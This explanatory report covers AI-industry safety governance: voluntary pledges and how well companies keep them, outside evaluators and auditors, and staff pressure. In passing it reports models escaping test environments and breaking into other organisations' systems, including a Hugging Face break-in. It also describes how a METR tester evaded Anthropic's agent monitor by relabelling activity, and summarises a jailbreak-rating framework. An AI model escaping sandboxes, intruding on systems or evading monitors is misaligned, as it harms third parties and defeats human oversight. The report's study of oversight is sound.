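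The founders also had to decide which companies the standards would cover. They did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or most developers of open models, though a sufficiently capable model could bring its developer in later. The Authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment. Critics feared that the large companies could use this power to burden smaller competitors, particularly developers of open models, who might have little say in the rules. Leaving those developers out is also a problem, because their models could be just as dangerous as those of the Authority's members.

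The choice of leaders could affect the Authority's independence. The people the working group discussed for senior posts included Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Some candidates had not yet been formally approached. Appointing Barnes would bring expertise but could create a conflict of interest if the Authority certified METR as an auditor.

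Enforcement is the largest gap in the plan. Stan noted that the reports did not set out the Authority's powers. The Authority could still publish a bad assessment, withdraw a certificate or expel a member without the legal backing that FINRA has, but those penalties would probably matter only if large customers or insurers insisted on certification. The companies hoped to launch the Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, and as of early December there was no public sign that it had started work.

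## Public safety pledges and whether companies keep them

AI companies seem to keep their public safety pledges only in part. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had done what they promised in 2023, and found it for an average of 53% of the items. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, although secrecy may explain some of that. A newer pledge, the September accord of 2026, now has deadlines, starting on 31 December, but nobody has announced a penalty for missing them.

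### How a pledge works

Whoever drafts a pledge decides what it leaves out. Companies that write their own will probably promise things they already do or expect to do soon. A government can ask for more, but it may have to weaken the text to get companies to sign.

The wording of a pledge determines whether anyone can tell that a company broke it. A company that promises to "take security seriously" can always point to something it has done. Suppose instead that it promises that, by 1 March, only staff who need a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) will have access to them. If other staff still have access on 2 March, it has broken the promise. But even a precise promise like this can be checked only by someone who can see the evidence, in this case the access list. Most outside checkers rely on what companies publish.

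Breaking a pledge also has to have consequences for the company. For the pledges below, these are mostly bad publicity and the displeasure of whoever arranged the pledge.

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | September accord, 2026 | Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafted it? | The Biden White House, with the companies | The British and South Korean governments, with the companies | Reportedly Mark Zuckerberg | The Ditchley Foundation, a non-profit |
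| What did companies promise? | Eight commitments on testing, security and public trust | To publish a safety framework, and to hold back models whose risks they cannot keep below their own thresholds | Internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | Ten principles, including human control of AI |
| How precise is it? | Mixed, with no deadlines | A clear deadline for the framework, but companies choose the thresholds | General text in September, dates added in December | Very general |
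| Who checks? | Nobody officially; journalists and academics have tried | Nobody officially; outsiders compare the frameworks | Each company's own auditor; a White House task force follows progress | Unclear |
| What does a breach cost? | Reputation | Reputation | No announced penalty | Unclear |

### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed the first pledge in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI signed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues took effect. The government later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but the commitments stayed in place.

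The July pledge covered less than its announcement suggested. In the announcement, which the think tank CNAS (2023) annotated, the companies promised internal and external security testing of "their AI systems before their release". The accompanying document limited the commitments to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. A company could therefore have released a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without testing it and still have kept the pledge. In September the White House changed the limit to models more powerful than a company's own best at the time.

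### How the 2025 study scored companies

Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. For each indicator, they searched every company's blog posts, technical reports, policies and other documents, and used an AI search tool to find documents they had missed. They ignored leaks and press reports, and stopped at the end of 2024.

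The indicators needed clearer definitions than the White House had given. One, for example, was whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety team. A company got the point if it identified such a team and documented that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection met this standard.

Two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Two people awarding points at random 53% of the time would have agreed on about half (0.53² + 0.47² = 0.50), so the scores contain real information but leave a good deal of room for interpretation. The whole team discussed the disagreements and settled on final scores. Ambiguous wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement.

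Like the AI Safety Index, these scores measure only what companies disclosed. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company had kept the commitment. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, so a company could honor the other seven without disclosing it and still score badly.

### What the study found

OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

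The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 45% for those that signed that September. These gaps do not show that joining the Forum or signing early made companies behave better. The Forum's members are large developers with safety staff and many publications, while some other signatories mostly do not develop models and had little to report on commitments such as protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the early signatories' existing practices better.

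| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-generated audio and images, or make them traceable | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 7 | 64% |
| Do research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Test models through internal and external red-teaming | 3 | 35% |
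| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

The weakest commitment has two averages because the study is inconsistent about Palantir. Wang and colleagues name it among 11 companies that scored zero on protecting weights, but their table of results gives it 100%. The other five companies' scores add up to 267 percentage points:

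- If Palantir scored zero, the average is 267 ÷ 16 = 17%.
- If Palantir scored 100%, the average is 367 ÷ 16 = 23%.

Protecting weights comes last either way. That matters because anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's monitoring and may be able to remove its safeguards. Some companies may have good defences they prefer not to describe to potential thieves. But at least one company published enough to satisfy each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without helping an attacker.

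The best score, for labelling, is inflated because half of the companies had no audio or image models and received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84%, which was still the highest score for any commitment. Most of them had a common technical standard to follow, which probably made this promise easier to keep.

One point for information sharing was also easy to earn. All 16 companies met the promise to join a forum because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. But the researchers found evidence that only OpenAI and Anthropic shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the institute test their models.

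Companies sometimes claimed more than the researchers would accept. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models. Wang and colleagues credited Meta for public reporting, but required more than public disclosure for information sharing. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who find security flaws, but had not specified that these covered its AI systems. Anthropic made checking easier with a web page that lists the actions it has taken on each commitment.

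An earlier check had similar results. A year after the first companies signed, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues report that she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information and working with outsiders. The agreement between the two checks is reassuring, though both relied on what the companies said about themselves.

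Neither check can show what the companies would have done without a pledge. All 16 reported on their models' capabilities, for example, but companies have a commercial reason to do that anyway. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories publish a report six months after making a pledge, explaining what they have done to meet each commitment. If the reports also described what had changed, outsiders could better judge whether the pledge had any effect.

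### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Seoul commitments came closer to a clear test because they included a deadline for publishing a document. At an AI summit there in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish a frontier safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, as well as companies from outside the United States, such as Mistral, Samsung, the Korean internet company Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

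METR's comparison of company frameworks, described earlier, gives a rough measure of how many companies kept this promise. It covers 12 companies, including 10 of the original 16 signatories. The six missing signatories are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. Meta published its framework in February 2025, but xAI published only a draft that month and did not replace it until August, so not all 10 were on time.

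Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the pledge to check. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Because they set those thresholds themselves, it is hard to prove that a company has broken this promise. Anthropic's February 2026 decision to stop promising an unconditional pause seems to conflict with the spirit of the Seoul text, but Anthropic could argue that it still complies because the text lets companies decide which risks are intolerable.

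### The September accord of 2026

The companies appear to have helped shape the September accord, which was signed at the White House. Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then wrote the draft (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). He opposed a joint slowdown, and the accord does not include one. Under the accord, "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to a quotation in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

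President Trump signed the accord on 29 September with six executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Reports from December list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign. No developer from outside the United States signed, so the accord has a narrower reach than the Seoul commitments.

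Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

1. The company sets up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
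3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems they find.

The reference to hacking came after Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed tests in which models reached beyond the test environment.

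The fourth commitment may be the most useful, because directors can order changes that an auditor can only recommend. But none of the four, as Mascellino describes them, requires a company to publish its auditor's findings or to hold back a model that fails an audit.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, and left open the possibility that the commitments could become law. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, an analysis for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Alex Pascal, who directs a Harvard research centre on the internet and society, was much more critical. Duball quotes him as saying that only strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce the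 risks.

It is unclear which agency, if any, would act against a company that broke a safety pledge. In principle, the Federal Trade Commission could treat a false public promise as deception. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI but, as Duball noted, did not mention the commission. The victims of an accident can still sue under ordinary law. For example, lawyers have brought a class action against OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the break-in at Hugging Face.

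The White House has at least appointed people to follow the accord's progress. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads its Super Intelligence Force, a task force named after Trump's preferred term for AI. In October, Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force had told companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". According to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, Clayton may also allow the industry to set up a self-regulatory body for safety and security standards. That could give a body such as the planned Standards Authority some of the official backing it lacks.

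### The deadlines agreed in December

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines that the White House then published:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up a team of its own staff to watch over the safety of its models |
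| 31 December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap, with dates, for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping the accord |

The dates make the accord easier to check, but the commitments attached to them are weaker than those in the September text. The companies promised in September that an auditor would assess their controls, but in December they promised only to hire one, and Stan points out that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The board committee was meant to ensure that companies fix their problems, but the companies need only "aim" to hold a meeting by the end of January.

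A company can hire its auditor a month before its standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no definite standards to audit against. Each company will write its own minimum standards, so two companies could pass their audits while doing quite different things. According to the Chinese technology site ITHome, the companies and officials have not fully defined the "key areas" that the new controls must monitor.

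Only the roadmap requires a public announcement. A company could form a safety team and hire an auditor by 31 December without telling anyone outside the government, or simply rename an existing team. OpenAI and Anthropic already have safety staff, outside evaluators and some form of board oversight, so they may not have to change much. The deadlines are probably a better test of SpaceX, since xAI scored a D in the December 2025 AI Safety Index.

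It is also unclear how firm the deadlines are. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, describes them as binding, while Stan calls the pledges voluntary. "Voluntary" seems more accurate, since LaCasse adds that nobody knows what consequences, if any, a company would face for missing a deadline.

The Frontier Model Forum has published technical reports partly to help companies keep voluntary commitments, according to Wang and colleagues. The Forum's recent *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* sets out a method for rating jailbreaks that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. It illustrates the kind of detail that the accord's signatories still need to settle. An assessor scores how much capability a jailbreak unlocks, how broad that capability is, how easily an attacker could use the jailbreak, and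 how easily one could discover it. The combined score places the jailbreak in a risk tier, so that companies can deal with the most dangerous jailbreaks first.

A common scale like this would let auditors compare failures at different companies. This one is a first version, open for public comment until 21 December, and the Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Microsoft and Amazon helped develop the framework but did not sign the accord, so a company that does not sign a pledge may still cooperate on the technical work behind it.

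### The Dumfries House Principles

The newest pledge is also the most general. King Charles III invited AI developers and others to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland, and two months of negotiations followed. The Ditchley Foundation, which organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the pledge. By early December 2026 the signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft.

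The signatories promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. Other principles concern the environment, prudence, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse notes that it is unclear how binding these commitments are. It would be hard to prove, for example, whether a company had respected human dignity. Signing such a statement requires almost nothing of a company by itself, but the statement may still be useful if it leads to something more specific, and King Charles said the talks had involved "robust debate".

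### Whether companies keep precise pledges more often

Wang and colleagues recommend that pledges state a specific goal and what evidence would show that a company has met it. The study's own scores do not show that companies keep such pledges more often than vague ones. The table compares some of the more precise promises of 2023 with some of the vaguer ones. Two of its counts depend on how one treats the conflicting scores for Palantir.

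| Promise | Wording | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Precise | 16 |
| Limit access to weights to staff who need it | Precise | 3 or 4 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | Precise | 1 or 2 |
| Advance AI safety research | Vague | 12 |
| Protect children | Vague | At least 10 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | Vague | 2 |
| Help citizens understand AI | Vague | 0 |

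Scores for both kinds of promise range from very high to very low. Commercial interest explains some of the results better than the wording of the promises does. Describing a model's abilities helps sell it, while monitoring staff for spies is expensive, and publishing details of the monitoring may be unwise.

However, the comparison probably overstates how often companies kept the vague promises. Where the text was unclear, the researchers gave a company credit for any constructive step, even if its other actions worked against the goal. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter definition of "protect children" could have reversed that score.

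Precise wording more clearly helps expose failures. Because the Seoul pledge had a deadline, outsiders could tell that xAI's final framework was about six months late. A pledge to "advance privacy" has no comparable date by which a company has failed. A precise pledge can also be too narrow, since a company can meet it by publishing a weak framework on time, or by hiring an auditor and then ignoring the results. Wang and colleagues also want pledges to suit each company's role, since a detailed promise about model weights achieves little if a company has no models of its own.

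The September accord may soon provide better evidence on the effect of deadlines, because it added dates to commitments the same six companies had made two months earlier. If several of them announce their first auditor in the last weeks of December, the deadline will probably be part of the reason. Its effect will be hard to measure, since the companies also know that the White House is watching and that a new Congress, which could turn the commitments into law, takes office in January.

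## How outside evaluators and auditors check companies

Outside evaluators have found faults in AI companies' safety systems that the companies' own staff had missed. But they can examine only what a company lets them, and usually nobody has to act on what they find. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard University, examined 179 serious findings from outside evaluations and found no specific and proportionate public response from the company to 154 of them (86%). AI companies have also promised more outside checks than the small number of experienced evaluators can easily carry out.

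### Four kinds of check

In a **model test**, evaluators measure what a model can do and how it behaves, for example whether it can plan a cyberattack. They usually send it tasks over the internet, much as a customer would. In an **audit of practices**, they examine the company, for example by checking whether staff ran every test that its safety framework requires.

In an **embedded evaluation**, evaluators work inside the company for weeks or months and can use its internal systems, read its documents and question its staff.

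A **safety case** is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The company writes it, breaking an overall claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each, and outsiders can then look for claims that the evidence does not support. Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies whether models secretly work against their developers, is testing four such claims at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward models for subverting OpenAI's control.
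- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If a model can hide its reasoning, the absence of known attempts proves little.

Most outside checks so far have been model tests, often run on the final version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo offers embedded evaluations and so has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing supports it, since the model had not been released. Part of the fault also lay in OpenAI's own security and monitoring.

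The term "third-party" can also be misleading. *FLARE-AI* (2026) reserves it for independent researchers and calls evaluators contracted by the company "second-party". By that stricter definition, many checks that companies describe as third-party are second-party.

### From contract to result

An outside evaluation usually begins with a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that it cover access, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protection. An evaluator may need to attack the company's systems, so the contract can include a "safe harbour" clause, in which the company promises not to sue over good-faith testing within agreed limits. In return, evaluators may have to use company laptops and leave their notes on site. According to *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR limits information about an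 unreleased model to the researchers directly involved, who discuss it only by codename.

The company then provides access. For a test in 2025, Anthropic gave outside evaluators an early version of a model and used a setting that kept the company from storing their questions and the model's answers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company that kept the questions could train its next model to pass the same test. The evaluators sent Anthropic summaries of their first findings so the company could try to reproduce them.

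Evaluators with deeper access to a company can find faults that testing its models would miss. In March 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The system covered only activity labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The researcher found that changing a single setting gave an agent's activity a different label, so the system did not monitor it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

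METR had more trouble at OpenAI, where it investigated the Hugging Face break-in with Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI control. The investigators planned to spend two days on site but spent six. They could not query the model involved or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. There was too much material for them to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

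Before publication, the company normally reviews a draft for factual errors and confidential information. Its powers vary from one agreement to another:

| Evaluation | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| METR's report on internal AI risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose, but not edit the report |
| METR and Redwood's investigation at OpenAI | Remove any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work |
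| Apollo's current work at OpenAI | Request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo's agreement also bars it from publishing something it learned from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. An employee's warning could therefore stay out of the report, though readers would know that something was missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement.

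The last step is the company's response. METR found a second flaw, which left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it in less than 24 hours. But METR's public report describes no formal procedure in case Anthropic had refused to fix it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a named senior employee be accountable for the response, that unresolved concerns go to the board, and that the most serious ones eventually go to a government body.

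### The main evaluators

METR is probably the best-known independent evaluator of the risk that people lose control of AI. Its website lists 25 technical staff, not counting its leadership. Its funding comes mostly from donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier developers' employees, but it relies on the companies for large amounts of free access to their models.

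METR depends more on the companies' permission than on their money. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 METR evaluation reports, 12 of them produced in partnership with developers. The other three covered models from DeepSeek and Alibaba that anyone could download. METR can test a public model without asking, but it needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model or the company's internal controls.

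Other evaluators specialise. SecureBio, a non-profit, works on biological risks, and Transluce, a non-profit research lab, builds tools for understanding how models behave. Goodfire, a company, studies what happens inside models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) develops standards for auditing. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded it in January 2026. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI defines four levels of assurance in its founding framework and argues that credible audits need deep access to non-public information.

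Outsiders still do a minority of the testing. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards and found that 68%, or about 353, were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear in different companies' system cards. Their funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and some evaluators get money from a developer they help to evaluate.

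Personal ties between evaluators and companies are another concern. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR.

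METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if it followed accountants' independence rules, under which having lived with or dated the people under audit would generally count as a conflict. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

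The point about access is the most serious, because METR could solve the other two by hiring more people and not assigning staff to companies they have close ties with. In an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not claimed to audit anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability". Its work inside companies now comes much closer to an audit.

### Conditions for embedded evaluators

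Dario Amodei made the most detailed offer of the company heads who backed embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman promised to match it. The offer included desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic could remove certain sensitive information from reports, such as security details and commercial secrets, but could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable.

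On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which promotes standards for independent evaluation, published an open letter setting out what it considered the minimum for such arrangements to be credible. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of several evaluation organisations. They set five conditions:

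1. **Independence.** AI companies do not own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it. Payment does not depend on the findings, and the evaluator has full editorial control.
2. **Several evaluators.** Each company admits more than one organisation, with expertise in different risks, and lets them report disagreements.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company has a limited time to remove information, and only for reasons such as security or privacy.
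4. **Protection from retaliation.** A company cannot punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and their funding is secure even if they reach one.
5. **Access.** Evaluators can use the same systems and data as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one to one.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets much of this list. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto what the six METR staff publish about its risks, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. Accenture would meet the independence condition only if it had no other significant business with Anthropic.

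OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run and the agreed access. It also recently stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, and the two have preliminarily agreed to another test.

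Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman promised in September. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the September accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Apollo's description, "a pilot towards embedded evaluations", supports this criticism. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. The Information reportedly found that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

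### How often companies publicly respond

Stephen Casper and three colleagues wrote the Belfer Center study to find out whether companies act on what outsiders discover. They narrowed down the evidence in four steps:

1. They collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. These contained 1,120 distinct findings.
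2. They kept 211 adverse findings that rested on tests or other data, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might represent a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.
3. They applied criteria for significant risk that they had set in advance, which 179 of the 211 findings met.
4. For each of the 179, they looked for a specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. They found one for 25 findings and none for 154.

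The last step counts as complete only if the company described a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the outside finding. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives hacking advice when users write in a rare language. The company's response counts if it announces that it retrained the model because of that report. A general statement about taking safety seriously would not count, nor would a fix the company made without telling anyone.

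Companies may therefore have acted on many of the 154 findings. They sometimes have good reason to keep quiet, since describing a fix can help an attacker find a way around it. A company may have found the same fault itself and seen no reason to credit an outsider, or fixed it along with many others in its next model. Companies had also had little time to respond to findings from summer 2026. Even METR's success at Anthropic would fail the test if only METR had described the fix in public.

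Unpublished fixes could greatly change the result. If companies had quietly dealt with half of the 154 findings with no publicly confirmed response, 77 would remain, or 43% of the 179. Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. The 86% measures how often the public cannot confirm a response, which is a serious weakness in a system that relies largely on publicity to make companies act. Even a documented response does not prove that the fix worked.

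The study also found effects on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action. Casper is not neutral, having signed the Evaluator Forum's letter and co-written the paper by Charnock and colleagues. Still, the study's main definitions are clear enough for a critic to apply them to the same public reports.

### How auditors work in finance and aviation

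Casper and colleagues compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in other industries and concluded that formal rules on access, response and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. Finance and aviation offer examples of such rules. For the United States, the table compares a listed company's financial auditor, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents, and an embedded AI evaluator.

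| | Financial auditor | NTSB | Embedded AI evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | A committee of the company's board | Congress gave it the job by law | The AI company |
| What may it see? | The records it needs to give an opinion | Wreckage, records and witnesses, by subpoena if necessary | What the contract allows |
| Who must act on its findings? | The company, which needs an audit opinion for its annual report | The transport department must answer each recommendation in writing within 90 days | Nobody, unless a contract or law requires it |
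| Can the company remove it? | Yes, but it must disclose the change | No | Yes, within the terms of the contract |

The NTSB cannot enforce its recommendations, but the transport department must answer them publicly, and the aviation regulator can ground an aircraft. A similar duty to reply would fill much of the gap the Belfer study found, without giving evaluators power over a company's products.

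Financial auditors are a less reassuring model, because the companies they audit pay them. Rules meant to limit this conflict require auditors, for example, to disclose relationships that might affect their independence, and make senior audit staff wait a year before taking a top financial job at a client. AI evaluators mostly follow policies that they or the Evaluator Forum wrote. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies' safety frameworks still sometimes lacked "genuinely independent audits".

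Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. The main American bank regulator keeps staff permanently at the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove them. An AI company that disliked its evaluators could decline to renew their contract, and would mainly risk its reputation.

Several proposals aim to reduce this dependence. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) objects that companies choose their own assessors and calls for a central body to accredit and fund assessors. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that both the company and an oversight body receive every full report. The company would document its corrections, and the evaluator would test again to check that they worked and caused no new faults. The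 Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public, for example if a company used having passed an easy assessment as a defence after an accident.

### Whether there are enough evaluators

Demand for evaluators is about to rise sharply. Each of the six companies in the September accord has promised to hire an outside auditor by the end of December. An Illinois law, SB 315, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission an independent audit every year from January 2028 and publish a summary. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also requires its signatories to use qualified outside evaluators.

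A rough calculation shows how many people continuous embedded evaluation would need. METR has six people at Anthropic and Apollo has six at OpenAI. If each of the accord's six signatories admitted two teams of that size, they would need:

6 companies × 2 teams × 6 people = 72 evaluators

That is almost three times METR's technical staff, and these people would have little time for model tests or incident investigations. The signatories may not all need teams of the same size, since Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. But the total would be higher if evaluators rotated between companies to avoid getting too close to them, or had to wait before joining a competitor.

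There are probably enough capable people to supply 72 evaluators, which is between 5% and 9% of the 760 to 1,520 people estimated earlier to be doing technical safety research. But most of them already have jobs, many at the companies that need checking. Hiring them as evaluators would take them away from other research, and few have examined a company from the inside.

Ordinary auditing and consulting firms could fill some of the gap. They know how to check whether a company followed its own procedures, which is much of what an audit of practices involves, but they are less likely to know whether a test was any good. Eric Syphard, an executive at the consulting firm Booz Allen, told Curi that many existing evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities or how much their responses vary.

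The work is also hard to standardise. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that an AI system can give different answers to the same question, and that a system that passed a test last month may behave differently today. Evaluators therefore have to repeat their tests, whereas an accountant can examine a year's accounts once. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the science of evaluation and the field's independence. AI agents can do some of the reading and testing, but METR's experience at OpenAI suggests that people still need to check the agents' work.

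A legal requirement could increase the supply of evaluators over time. An opinion article in Fortune (2026) argues that a proposed federal law, the FRONTIER Act, would make independent verification a profession and allow insurers to cover AI risks. That seems plausible, because people are more likely to train for a job that companies are sure to need every year. The six signatories can probably each find an auditor of some kind by the end of December, but there are not yet enough experienced evaluators to give all six the continuous, specialised scrutiny that the Evaluator Forum's letter describes.

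## How researchers and staff put pressure on AI companies

Researchers and employees have forced AI companies to change how they treat departing staff, and they probably helped persuade some companies to give outside evaluators access. But no letter, resignation or protest has clearly stopped a company from training a model. Staff have the most power when many act together and the company cannot replace them, which is rare.

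### What individuals can do

| Means | What it costs the person | How it could change a company's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Little for an academic; an employee may anger managers | Shows executives and politicians how many experts share a view |
| Shared research position | Time, and often the employer's permission | Gives rival companies a common method or standard to adopt |
| Whistleblowing | Possibly a job, legal fees and future work in the industry | Gives directors, regulators or the public evidence they lacked |
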